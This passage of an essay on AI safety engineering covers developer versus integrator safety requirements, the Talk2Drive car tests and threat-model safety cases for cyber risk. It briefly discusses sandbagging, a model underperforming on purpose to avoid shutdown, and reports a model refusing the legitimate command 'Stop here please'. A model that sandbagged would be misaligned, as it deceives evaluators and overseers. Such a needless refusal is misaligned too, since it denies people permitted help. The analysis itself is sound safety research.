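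Misuse also undermines the probabilities in the calculation. Unlike rain that obscures a camera's view, a person whose request the model refuses can change their approach and try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. McDermid and colleagues note that published tests of such attempts showed success rates in the tens of per cent, whereas safety engineers may aim for one dangerous failure in a million operations. They add that nobody can tell whether the higher rate is acceptable without knowing the context.

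### The case that safety is not a property of a model

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument in AI Snake Oil mainly on misuse. They had found in small tests that language models could write persuasive phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. But the email itself may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the web page or file, which the attacker doesn't have to show the model. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, including legitimate marketing.

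They extend the argument to disinformation. Even if a model never wrote anything false, someone could add misleading context to its summaries of true news stories. Research they cite found that true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false material did. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where the attack arrives, such as in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

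This argument is strong when harmful and harmless requests look alike and the attacker controls what the model sees. It is much weaker when the harm is a wrong dose, because the pharmacist and the patient both want the right answer and neither is hiding anything. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude excessive reliance on flawed medical advice from their essay, and say that studying models makes sense for understanding that kind of harm.

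The essay also allows exceptions within misuse. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to produce them. The essay at first also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but a reader pointed out that the model can't know whether the subject has consented, so it would have to refuse all intimate images. Many developers accept that loss, though they would not accept a ban on emails. The correction suggests that asking how much legitimate use the developer loses by forbidding the whole category is a more useful test than the one in the essay's title.

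Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, draws a stronger conclusion from Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety: a developer that has no system to start from can't make any claim about safety. He therefore calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron. An accurate facial recognition system, he argues, can still help somebody persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for aircraft are often wrong, but flights remain safe because pilots receive new measurements and know how to respond.

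Part of this disagreement is about the word "safety". Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that its meaning in AI has spread beyond its meaning in safety science to include less severe harms and entirely new kinds of harm. If safety means acceptable risk in a defined context, Dobbe's conclusion follows almost from the definition. That still leaves developers with options. Dobbe says that changes to the model, its filters or its interface may help with various risks, and that in many safety-critical settings a simpler, less general model may be the more logical choice.

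### What the developer alone can do

A developer can still derive some safety requirements without a surrounding system, because some abilities are dangerous in almost any context. If a developer releases a model to 100 million people and 1 in 10 million of them wants to commit mass murder, ten such people will have access to it. That rate is invented, but even without knowing each user, the developer can be more confident that a few such people exist than that a particular pharmacist will check a dose. For an ability such as helping to make a biological weapon, the possible harm is so great that even a few misusers matter.

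McDermid and colleagues, who otherwise insist on context, partly support this reply. They compare abilities such as automated cyber-attack to what aircraft engineers call "particular risks", meaning failures with far-reaching effects. A bursting engine, for example, can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at the same time. But they don't think the comparison removes the need for context, because a model that could obtain computers to run extra copies of itself might use them to attack somebody or to do something harmless, such as produce pictures of cats.

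Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the biological example. They argued in 2024 that information about creating pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. Most of a terrorist's questions would concern ordinary biology, so the only way to ensure that a model never helped one would be to make it refuse all bioengineering requests. Their first point depends on how much models can help with the hard parts, which can change with every new model. The second still holds, because vaccine researchers need much of the same knowledge as a terrorist would.

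Their own recommendations leave room for measuring such abilities. They recommend that red teams, groups of testers who imitate attackers, give early warning when models make new kinds of attack possible. A red team can do this before anyone knows who will use the model to attack or against whom. Developers and defenders would both need its findings, although these would show only what the model makes possible and not whether a given product is safe.

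Another reply is that a developer can take some measures that an integrator can't. Feakins and colleagues point out that developers can change how they train a model to limit its ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An integrator can filter its own product but can't remove the ability from other products that use the model. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't remove the ability from copies people already have either. This supports the claim in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some measures belong in the model, at least for harms that a filter in one product would not prevent.

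The developer is also best placed to deal with a fault that appears in many products at once. Relins and Birks, despite their emphasis on context, say that a model's bias and its fluent but unreliable explanations carry over into every system built on it. McDermid and colleagues ask what would happen if the booking systems for every form of transport went wrong in the same way at the same time. An airline could miss that hazard even after analysing its own booking system thoroughly.

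A law teacher who commented on the essay at AI as Normal Technology made the simpler objection that society requires aircraft and medicines to be safe in ordinary use, even though people can misuse them too. The comparison is fair, but regulators approve a medicine for particular conditions and doses, and an aircraft has a manual that sets limits on how to fly it. A general-purpose model has no ordinary use in this sense unless somebody defines one.

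Narayanan, Kapoor and Dobbe are therefore right that no test of a model can by itself establish that the products built on it are safe. The replies show that a developer can still justify some requirements before it knows the context, particularly where the harm would be extreme, the requirement would hinder few legitimate uses, or nobody else could act in time. The misplaced decimal point is not such a case. The developer can measure the error rate, publish it and retrain the model to reduce it. But whether 1 error in 10,000 is good enough depends on whether a pharmacist reads the answer, which the developer must either learn from the integrator or assume.

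## Can the missing context be assumed by the developer or supplied by the integrator?

Car part suppliers often have to design a part before they know which car will use it. A chip maker may sell the same microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip, to firms that build steering systems, brakes and electric windows. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, lets such suppliers work from assumptions about how their parts will be used. The developer of a general-purpose model could try the same method and leave each integrator to check whether the assumptions hold in its product.

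### The safety element out of context

The standard's guideline (ISO, 2012) has a chapter on parts developed without a specific vehicle, which it calls safety elements out of context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier is designing a chip for power steering. With no real car to analyse, the supplier imagines a plausible one and decides that the main hazard is the steering turning by itself. It assumes that the car will have a separate switch that cuts power to the steering motor within 50 milliseconds of a warning from the chip. From this it derives a requirement that the chip detect its own faults and send the warning within 20 milliseconds.

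The supplier then publishes its assumptions and the evidence that the chip meets the requirement. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) lists what car makers should receive. The list includes assumptions about the finished car, such as its other safety mechanisms, and about the part's surroundings, such as its electrical connections. It also includes a safety manual explaining how to install, configure and test the part.

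The integrator analyses the hazards of the real car and compares the results with the assumptions. The chip and the switch together take 70 milliseconds, so they are fast enough if the steering can misbehave for 100 milliseconds before the driver loses control. A car that allows only 60 milliseconds needs a faster switch or a different chip. Chip maker Microchip's glossary, *Abbreviations and Definitions*, states that the integrator must verify and fulfil every assumption. The engineers who reused Ariane 4 software in the Ariane 5 rocket relied on assumptions that the new rocket did not meet.

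Suppliers can check some of their assumptions with customers. In Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context*, a trade-press article, Michael Frese of the chip maker Renesas says his company designs for certain use cases and confirms them with car makers and their main suppliers at the start of development. He says those customers should set the safety goals, because a component company doesn't have the requirements for the full system.

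Other industries leave less room for assumed context. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) points out that the US aviation regulator certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. The regulator examines software as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

McDermid and colleagues use an electric motor to illustrate a weakness of the car industry's method. Covering every possible arrangement of the motor was harder than analysing one real design. The arrangement can change the hazard. If one motor drives both front wheels and delivers too much power, the car surges forward. If each wheel has its own motor and only one delivers too much power, the car may pull to one side. A car maker has to analyse only the arrangement it has chosen, but the supplier has to find requirements that work for all of them.

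### Trying it on a general-purpose model

The developer of a general-purpose model could start with one assumed use, such as the pharmacists' tool, for which the earlier calculation allowed 1 wrong dose in 1,000 answers. The developer would publish this limit, the model's test results, and the assumption behind the limit, that pharmacists miss only 1 in every 1,000 wrong doses. A hospital could then check how often its own pharmacists miss wrong doses.

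This would be a proper safety requirement, because a tester can check it and a reader can trace it to a harm. But it covers only one of the thousands of uses the developer sells the model for. Assuming more uses leads to the same difficulty as with the motor, but worse. A motor only turns a shaft, and engineers can list the ways to connect it to a car, but nobody has such a list for a language model.

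Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a middle course, in which developers and governments study a range of representative applications in detail and carry out a hazard analysis for each. They object to studying only the worst cases, because a minor risk may become intolerable when a widely used model repeats it on a vast scale. Representative cases would show which claims about a model are most useful to integrators. A requirement derived for a typical hospital would still need to be checked against the actual hospital where the model is used.

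Some useful promises depend on fewer assumptions. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, has a category for car software that performs no specific safety function but has dependable timing and tolerates unusual input. A model's developer could similarly promise a maximum response time, or a period during which it will not change the model. Neither promise would ensure that a dose is correct, but an integrator needs this information to design the rest of its product.

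### Documents that already contain assumptions

Developers already publish some assumptions of use, though rarely under that name. Their usage policies list forbidden uses, and some require a qualified person to review advice on subjects such as health or law. Many developers publish model cards, which describe what a model is for, how they tested it and where it performs badly. ISO/IEC 12792, a standard on AI transparency (ISO, 2025), covers intended purposes, limitations, and recommended and precluded uses.

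In the European Union, some of this is a legal duty. Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must give integrators enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. An annex sets the minimum contents:

- the tasks the developer intends the model to perform, and the types of system that can include it
- the acceptable-use policy and the licence
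- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means of integrating the model
- information about the data used to train and test it

Developers who sign the EU Code of Practice commit to recording such information on a standard form. This duty does not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence unless they fall into the EU AI Act's "systemic risk" category.

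These documents give an integrator much less information than a chip's safety manual does. The annex does not require an error rate for any task, so a hospital would learn how much text the model accepts but not how often it misplaces a decimal point. The assumptions are also less useful. In the steering example, the supplier used the assumed switch to calculate a limit for the chip. A developer could make a similar calculation from a policy that a professional must review medical advice. Without that calculation, the policy only makes the integrator responsible for catching errors, with no estimate of how many to expect.

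### Who checks the assumptions?

A car maker has engineers who can check a supplier's assumptions, and a standard requires them to do so. The developer of a general-purpose model can't see whether a pharmacist reads the model's answers. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *An end to end view of AI safety* recommends sharing better information about where AI systems come from, in both directions between development and deployment.

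Once the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk products take effect, the makers of those products will have duties that include managing risk. But in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) ask whether companies will have to meet such duties without access to the inner workings of the model they have bought.

Many users have no engineering process. Suppose the manager of a care home pastes a resident's medication list into a chat service, asks for a timetable and pins it up for the night staff. She has built a small safety-related system from the model, the timetable and the staff who follow it. She hasn't analysed its hazards and probably hasn't read the usage policy. If the developer wrote that policy assuming a qualified person would check the timetable, the assumption is false and the developer doesn't know.

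Chip suppliers rarely have this problem, because steering a car with a microcontroller takes a great deal of engineering, which tends to exclude people who couldn't check the supplier's assumptions. Someone can put a language model to a comparable use by writing one sentence, so the effort required is too small to exclude those people.

### The integrator's hazard analysis

An integrator with engineers can derive requirements in the ordinary way. Bloomfield and Rushby divide safety engineering into eight steps and conclude that, for a general-purpose model, integrators have to carry out the first five, from describing the environment to checking that the safety requirements deal with all the hazards.

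That check often sends engineers back to the hazard analysis, because a protection can create new hazards. If they add a system to put out fires among an aircraft's electronics, for example, they have to consider what happens when that system fails. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the failures of modern aircraft to mistakes in checking the requirements, and say that none came from failing to check the finished system against its requirements.

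The car industry's newer guidance also starts from the surrounding system. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals with dangerous behaviour of the whole vehicle. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, describes the "encompassing system" early in its chapter on safety requirements.

An integrator can also find out how people work in practice. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes intensive-care wards where nurses are supposed to have a written prescription before they give a drug. In an emergency, a nurse may act on a doctor's spoken instruction and receive the prescription later. An AI tool that refused to continue without a prescription could delay urgent treatment. A hospital could discover this hazard by watching its own staff, but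 the model's developer would be unlikely to think of it.

### Deviation classes

McDermid and colleagues propose a way to connect what the developer knows about the model with what the integrator knows about the product. The developer would identify "deviation classes", general ways in which a model can depart from intent. Each integrator would then use guidewords from a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to work out what these classes mean in its own product.

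Chemical engineers devised HAZOP to examine plant designs. They go through the flows in a design one by one and use a short list of guidewords to ask how each might go wrong. The software version includes the guidewords "omission", when an expected output doesn't arrive, and "commission", when an output arrives that should not.

A hypothetical hospital uses a language model to write leaflets telling patients how to take their medicines at home. The model receives the hospital's prescription record, which contains the correct drugs and doses. The developer has published two deviation classes: text that does not match its source, and refusal of a legitimate request.

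| Deviation class | Guideword | Hazard in this hospital | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text does not match its source | Omission | The leaflet leaves out a blood thinner, and the patient stops taking it | Software checks that every drug in the record is in the leaflet |
| Text does not match its source | Commission | The leaflet adds a drug, and the patient takes old tablets found at home | Software blocks any drug that is not in the record |
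| Text does not match its source | Wrong value | The leaflet says 50 mg instead of 5 mg | Software compares every dose with the record |
| Model refuses a legitimate request | Omission | A patient goes home with morphine and no instructions | A nurse hands over a standard printed leaflet |

The developer could identify both classes without knowing about the hospital, and the hospital could identify the harms without knowing how the model works. A company that makes a fiction-writing app might find no hazard in either class.

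The developer could also measure how often each deviation occurs. But if it measured mismatches in summaries of news stories, the hospital could not assume the same rate for leaflets about medicines. The list might also be incomplete, and the hospital would then have to find the missing deviations through its own tests.

### What the model must do and what the checks must do

Suppose the hospital produces 100,000 leaflets a year and will tolerate one serious injury in ten years from a tenfold dose. Half the patients who receive such a leaflet follow it, and one in ten of those is seriously injured. The number of wrong leaflets that may reach patients is then:

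0.1 injuries a year ÷ (0.5 × 0.1) = 2 leaflets a year, or 1 in 50,000

If the model had to achieve this alone, testers would need about 150,000 independent leaflets without a tenfold error to be 95% confident that it did. If the comparison software misses 1 wrong dose in 1,000, the model could make the error in up to 1 leaflet in 50, and testers would need only about 150 leaflets without one.

The hospital still has to show that the software misses no more than 1 wrong dose in 1,000. This is much easier than testing the model to 1 in 50,000, because engineers can plant wrong doses in 3,000 correct leaflets and count how many the software catches. But the planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones, so if the model sometimes writes "half a tablet" where the record gives milligrams, the tests have to include that error. The hospital might also want a more accurate model to save work,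 since an error in 1 leaflet in 50 would leave staff with about 2,000 leaflets a year to correct.

Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of check a guard and recommend it where a result is hard to produce but easy to check. They argue that testing a model without seeing how it works can provide only very low confidence in it, so another component generally has to compensate. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they say that products consisting mainly of a language model cannot work dependably without external checking.

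Much of what people want from a language model is hard to check. Software can compare two numbers, but it can't easily detect that "take one when you need it" might lead a patient to skip a daily medicine. Catching this takes a pharmacist or another AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the checks will probably involve more AI, and that for open-ended work such as research or correspondence it is hard even to specify what a correct answer is. A second model developed independently probably makes the product safer, but engineers can't show how much safer because it may share the first one's errors.

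The hospital could avoid this difficulty by letting the model choose only from a list of approved sentences. Software could then check the whole leaflet, but the hospital would lose much of the flexibility that led it to choose a general-purpose model.

Some requirements apply to the model whatever checks the hospital adds. The model has to answer before the patient leaves, and it has to write doses in a form the software can find. It also must not refuse so often that nurses are always handing out the standard leaflet. An integrator can test several models against these requirements and choose the best, but it can do little to change a model that fails them.

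Habli and colleagues illustrate what the integrator gives up with a system that learned to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Sudden dose changes can cause dangerous swings in blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. The original model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The engineers changed the training process to penalize large dose changes, adjusted the model's inputs and retrained it, which reduced the figure to 8%.

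An integrator that uses someone else's model through an API can't redesign the model's training like this. Some developers let customers train a model further on their own examples, but Feakins and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which even seemingly harmless examples had unintended effects.

### Where the model fits in the BIG argument

Habli and colleagues use their BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument to show how evidence from a developer and an integrator might fit into one safety case. The top-level argument is an ethical one, that the benefits and risks of using AI are fairly shared. One or more system arguments support it, each starting from the hazards of a particular system in a defined context. In aviation, for example, there might be one for ground equipment and another for equipment in the aircraft.

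Each system argument depends on arguments about the models in that system. For a purpose-specific model, the argument follows AMLAS and traces the model's requirements to the system's hazards. For a general-purpose model, the argument is meant to show, for each dangerous capability, either that the model lacks it or that controls keep the risk acceptable. Companies often adapt a general-purpose model for a specific job, so an optional link can connect the two arguments.

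In the leaflet example, the purpose-specific argument would include the hospital's tests for dose errors and evidence that giving the model the prescription record makes its leaflets more accurate. The general-purpose argument would include the developer's evidence that the model can't help someone make a biological weapon.

The link between the two model arguments is of limited use so far, because Habli and colleagues don't specify what information should pass across it. The general-purpose argument is about capabilities such as helping with weapons, while the hospital needs to know about mistakes in ordinary text. Deviation classes could supply the missing information. Habli and colleagues say that safety arguments for frontier models are at an early stage and have not been independently scrutinized, and they call for case studies of real systems.

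Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, apply the BIG argument to companies that put closed-source models into safety-critical products. They warn that the way developers build these models can be too complex for established, context-specific methods.

### A language model in control of a car

Feakins and colleagues, one of them from Jaguar Land Rover, tested an integrator's safety argument in practice. They used Talk2Drive, an open-source program for controlling a car by voice. One AI model transcribes the driver's speech, and a language model uses the transcript to select a command for the car. The researchers spoke 30 instructions, ten each for a highway, an intersection and a car park, and repeated the test with four language models.

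They examined one hazardous event, delayed steering, and two possible causes. The first was a slow response. The fastest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, averaged 1.8 seconds from speech to command, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 50 metres. The longest delay with Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which works through a problem in steps before it answers, was 105 seconds, during which the car would travel nearly 3 kilometres.

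The second cause was poor "value alignment", meaning here that the model does not do what people intend. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request. This refusal would be a nuisance in a chat window, but it is a hazard in a car, and a HAZOP would class it as an omission.

In another failure, the driver asked the car to slow down and move to the right lane. The transcription model produced no text, but Claude Opus 4.5 still selected a change to the left lane. This is a commission failure, and testing the language model with correct transcripts would not have revealed it.

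Thirty instructions are too few to estimate how often such failures happen, as Feakins and colleagues say. Newer models have replaced all four, so the response times are also out of date. But the tests show that these failures can occur, even with a good microphone and no traffic.

The safety argument that Feakins and colleagues tried to write remained incomplete. To meet the argument's requirements, they looked to ISO/PAS 8800, which has only a few short sections on value alignment. One of its suggestions is to specify the values the system should follow. With a language model, this usually means writing instructions in plain language and relying on the model to follow them, which nobody has shown to be dependable enough for a car. They also couldn't say how a safety monitor for the steering commands would work. The integrator also lacks evidence, because car makers normally expect to trace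 a machine-learning component from its training data to its final tests, and the buyer of a closed model can't do this.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest addressing the shortage of information in two ways. Developers could give integrators their safety evidence and the technical means to attach external checks, and governments could encourage safety cases for whole systems to supplement model cards. Neither measure would speed up a model that responds too slowly to steer a car.

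### Which uses can this approach cover?

An integrator can derive sound requirements when it has engineers, a defined task and an output that something else can check in time. The medicine leaflets meet these conditions, at least for drug names and doses. For free text, the integrator can still trace a requirement to a harm, but it has to rely on human reviewers and measure how much they miss. This approach does not yet work for steering a car with a language model, because each command must arrive within a moment and nobody has a proven way to check it that quickly.

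The approach doesn't protect people like the care-home manager, who build something hazardous without realising it. A developer can write assumptions for them, but nobody does the integrator's part. The approach also fails against deliberate misuse, because it relies on the user to check that the conditions for safe use are met, and someone who wants to poison a relative has no reason to check. To write requirements that guard against this kind of misuse, the developer has to start from the harm the person intends and work out how the model might help them.

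## How do threat models stand in for a hazard analysis?

A hazard analysis starts with a system and identifies how it could harm somebody, whereas a threat model starts with a person who wants to cause harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) showed how a developer could work from threat models to a test for a general-purpose model. It was the first detailed template of a safety case for a frontier model, with every step from the overall claim to a test result, though other researchers had already sketched parts of one.

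Goemans and colleagues chose cyberattacks for their template because researchers already understood the near-term risk fairly well. They use an inability argument, meaning that the model is safe to release because it can't give attackers significant help even without safeguards. This was the simplest argument available, and developers largely relied on it in 2024, often without stating it.

### From an attacker to a test score

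Goemans and colleagues begin with the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They don't quantify "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical threshold reliably, and they leave it to others to weigh the risk against the model's benefits. They then divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use techniques attackers already use, and novel ones, which would use methods nobody knows yet. They derive tests of the model only from the conventional attacks.

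The developer writes a list of threat models, which Goemans and colleagues call risk models. In their main example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, who knows little about cybersecurity and has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The attacker finds and exploits vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or networks that can let an intruder in, to attack critical national infrastructure such as the electricity or water supply.

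The danger is that the model could raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. The apprentice has the same budget, so the two differ mainly in skill. Goemans and colleagues define seven levels of attacker, up to a well-resourced state, and count the model's help as "uplift" only if it raises an attacker to a higher level.

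The developer can't test this by asking a data analyst to attack a power station, so it needs proxy tasks that are safe to run and indicate the same ability. The template uses two sets of "capture-the-flag" exercises, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. In each exercise, the participant must find a string of text hidden in a practice system. Grading is easy because it only requires checking whether the participant found the string.

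The developer also has to choose whether the model does the exercises alone, does them with hints from a person, or helps volunteers do them. Trials with volunteers show most directly what a novice gains from the model, but they are expensive and hard to design. Automated tests instead cover the danger that someone with technical skills might build the model into a program that works through an attack by itself.

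The chain ends with a testable claim that the model did not score higher than the apprentice baseline on the vulnerability-discovery tasks in automated tests with human oversight. The baseline is the score that apprentices achieve without the model, for example with only an internet search. The developer can measure it in an experiment or ask experts to estimate it.

This final claim is slightly weaker than the threat model requires. Suppose non-experts solve 10 of 50 tasks and apprentices solve 20. A model that solves 20 passes the test because it has not scored higher than the baseline. But a non-expert who gives the tasks to that model does as well as an apprentice, which is the outcome the developer wanted to rule out. Even a model that solves 18 might be enough if the person can solve two of the tasks it can't. The developer would need to set the limit some way below the baseline or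 also run trials with volunteers.

### A ceiling in place of a floor

The steps resemble those that Hawkins and colleagues followed from a pedestrian crossing to the requirements on a neural network.

| Step | Pedestrian detector | Cyber template |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The car hits a pedestrian | An attacker damages critical infrastructure |
| How the component contributes | The network fails to detect someone on the crossing | The model helps a non-expert attack with an apprentice's skill |
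| Context | A particular car, camera and road | An imagined attacker with $1,000 and several weeks |
| Requirement in plain terms | Identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 metres away | Do not raise a non-expert to apprentice level |
| Measurable requirement | Accuracy of at least 0.93 | Score no higher than the apprentice baseline |
| Test | Labelled images in varied light and poses | Capture-the-flag exercises |
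| Check on the requirement | Simulate a car whose detector only just meets it | Compare with human scores and ask experts whether the tasks resemble attacks |

The requirement on the pedestrian detector sets a minimum level of performance, while the requirement on the language model sets a maximum.

When a requirement sets a ceiling on capability, a badly run test makes the model more likely to pass. If a tester gives a language model poor instructions or leaves out a tool it needs, the model solves fewer tasks and stays under the ceiling. In the pedestrian case, a tester who photographs the crossing through a dirty lens makes the network miss more pedestrians and fail, and somebody investigates. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly.

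A ceiling can also rule out useful abilities. It does no harm if a network detects more pedestrians than required, but limiting a model's ability to find vulnerabilities also makes it less useful to power station staff who need to find and repair them. Buhl and colleagues list such defensive uses among the issues that anyone making an inability argument still has to account for.

In the cyber template, the imagined attacker takes the place of the operating context. This is useful because a developer can describe an attacker without knowing who its own customers are. The developer still has to state how it will release the model, because the release method determines whether the developer can withdraw the model later.

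However, an engineer can learn less from an imagined attacker than from a real road. The cyber template includes no estimate of how many people would use the model to attack infrastructure, or how many of those attacks the operators would stop. Without these estimates, the ceiling is at apprentice level because that is the next level up, and nobody has shown that the risk becomes unacceptable there.

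McDermid and colleagues say that classical safety analysis traces how faults and failures combine to cause harm, while developers of frontier models mostly evaluate what a model can do. They say the capability levels in Google DeepMind's safety framework are "not hazards or failure modes". A threat model is closer to a hazard than a capability alone is, because it includes an attacker and a target. But it doesn't show what else has to go wrong before anyone is hurt, and engineers need to know that to decide how much of the protection each component must provide.

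### The list of attackers

A developer that declares a model safe after working through a list of threat models assumes that the list is complete. Safety engineers make the same assumption about their lists of hazards, and the prostate-cancer system showed that it can be wrong. But safety engineers can work through a system's design to find hazards, while developers have no comparable description of everything an attacker might try.

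Goemans and colleagues make this assumption explicit in their template by including, at almost every level, a side-claim that the breakdown has left nothing out. The developer has to support some of these side-claims with evidence. For instance, it must justify its choice of threat models by citing work from authoritative outsiders or having them check its own. Other side-claims remain assumptions, such as that the developer has identified every important reason why a test might understate the model's ability.

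Goemans and colleagues also treat conventional and novel attacks as logically covering all cyberattacks, but their definitions don't quite support this. They define conventional attacks as using techniques that are well understood and currently observed, and novel attacks as using speculative AI capabilities for unknown methods. A technique that researchers have published but no attacker has yet used fits neither definition. The developer could define "novel" as anything not conventional, but its plan for novel attacks would then have to cover a much larger group of attacks.

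The list could also become very long. Six of the seven attacker levels can rise to a higher one, so even three means of attack and three kinds of target would produce 54 threat models. Buhl and colleagues say it is "virtually impossible" to assess every risk scenario individually when a developer releases a model for open-ended use. Some methods of attack are also secret for national security reasons, and a developer can learn of these only by working with the government.

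Even a long list would leave out attacks that increase in number but not in skill. Suppose an expert who used to attack one company a week uses the model to attack 100. The attacker is still at expert level, so by the template's definition the model has provided no uplift. A well-resourced state can't receive uplift either, because it is already at the highest level. Goemans and colleagues recognise that their framework needs to cover larger and more frequent attacks, as well as attacks an AI system might carry out by itself. The list also leaves out harms without an attacker, such as a wrong dose of medicine.

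### Easy attacks and hard ones

Because developers can't test every threat model, Goemans and colleagues ask them to test at least the "easiest", which involve the least sophisticated abilities. They argue that a model that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to be of high concern under other threat models.

This assumes that everyone gains skills in the same order. That is roughly true of people, since an expert can usually do what an apprentice can, but less clearly true of language models, which can do well on some difficult tasks and badly on simpler ones.

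The inference also leaves out how much help each attacker needs. A model may have to be more capable to help a non-expert carry out an attack than to help an expert. The non-expert needs help with every stage, so the model has to be competent at all of them and able to explain them. The expert may need help with only one, such as searching a million lines of code for a particular kind of mistake. A model that could do only this might be valuable to the expert but would be of little use to the non-expert.

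Car engineers make a similar inference if they test a detector in thick fog and assume that it will also work in mist. The lane-keeping team relied less on this inference because they specified performance requirements for each set of driving conditions. A developer could likewise test at least one threat model for each level of attacker, but they would then need a separate baseline for each level, and the skills of a state's hackers would be much harder to measure than those of data analysts.

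### From exercises to real attacks

Goemans and colleagues describe proxy tasks as ones on which performance correlates with the dangerous ability. But their argument holds only if a model's failure at the tasks implies that the threat model is of no concern, and a correlation doesn't guarantee that. If a task demands something that real attackers can manage without, a model may fail it and still be dangerous.

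The human baselines are uncertain too. Volunteers in a study may be less determined than real attackers and face different practical limits. Goemans and colleagues say that the shortage of reliable data from such trials makes an inability safety case less credible. They add that combined scores may miss some of what a model can do in practice, because abilities can interact. They suggest asking outsiders to validate the choice of tasks and thresholds.

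The developer must also show that its testers brought out the model's full ability. How much effort this takes depends on the attacker in the threat model. Limited effort may be enough if the attacker is a non-expert. If the attacker is a state, the testers should give the model tools, build software around it and train it on worked examples until they know of no other method likely to produce a large improvement. A state might still do better, for instance by training the model on a private collection of vulnerabilities.

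Goemans and colleagues recommend a conservative ceiling so that a modest improvement after release doesn't make the model dangerous. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case includes a margin for one year of expected improvements in the instructions and software that people use with the model. Once improvements exceed that margin, the developer has to prepare a new safety case, whereas a requirement on a pedestrian detector can stay in place if the car and the road don't change.

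A model might also sandbag, meaning underperform on purpose, for example to avoid being shut down. Goemans and colleagues considered this very unlikely in 2024 models. They suggested training the model on correct solutions to reveal any hidden ability, but warned that this could fail if the solutions were poor examples for that model. McDermid and colleagues question how strong an inability argument can be unless people can see and understand how the model works, which they consider unrealistic even for simple general-purpose models.

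### Attacks that nobody has thought of

Developers can't write tests for attack methods that don't exist yet, so Goemans and colleagues propose watching for them after release. They support the claim that the model "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks" with evidence that the developer monitors the model's use and the wider threat, will revise the safety case if something new appears, and can take the model offline quickly.

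Feakins and colleagues object that this claim rests directly on evidence, without an argument for why the evidence is enough. The missing argument matters because good monitoring can show at most that the developer would notice a novel attack and limit the damage, not that the model poses no risk of one.

A year before that criticism, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) sketched the missing argument in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, using only hypothetical figures. They suppose that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline, and that in the past, no novel attack has caused losses of more than $1 billion within seven days of its detection. They infer that an attack using the model would not do so either.

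They then divide the seven days into steps. Monitoring must detect every novel attack within one day, and the developer must take the model offline within one day of learning that its safety claim is false. That leaves up to five days to revise the safety case, provided there is no delay between the steps. These are proper requirements because each can be traced to a harm and tested, for instance by rehearsing a shutdown. But they apply to the developer's staff and procedures, not to the model.

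Barrett and colleagues don't claim the argument is strong. Attackers try to avoid detection, and some have exploited vulnerabilities for long periods before anyone noticed. The $1 billion limit covers only financial harm and excludes losses before detection, which could be the largest part. Managers might ignore the emergency procedure under pressure, and Goemans and colleagues had already warned that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model. A shutdown would achieve little if the developer had published the weights.

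Barrett and colleagues also calculated how certain each step would have to be. In a fragment of the argument with seven parts that must all be true, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires 99.3% confidence in each part, because 0.993^7 is about 0.95. It is hard to be that sure that executives will shut down a profitable product within a day. With the same confidence in each part, an argument with 20 parts would give 87% confidence in its conclusion. The calculation assumes that the parts are independent, and the result could improve if several different arguments supported the same claim.

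In another exercise, Barrett and colleagues used 50 instances of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, as a panel of experts. The panel rated all but one of the objections that Goemans and colleagues had listed against their own template as highly likely to hold. This is weak evidence, because instances of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Barrett and colleagues also expect that developers could deal with most of the objections with more work on the safety case.

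### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins and colleagues think a threat model appears analogous to what safety engineers call a hazardous event, meaning an event that can cause harm. After identifying such an event, engineers assess the risk and try to eliminate or reduce it, and someone takes responsibility for accepting the remaining risk. The cyber template instead goes straight from the threat model to a test.

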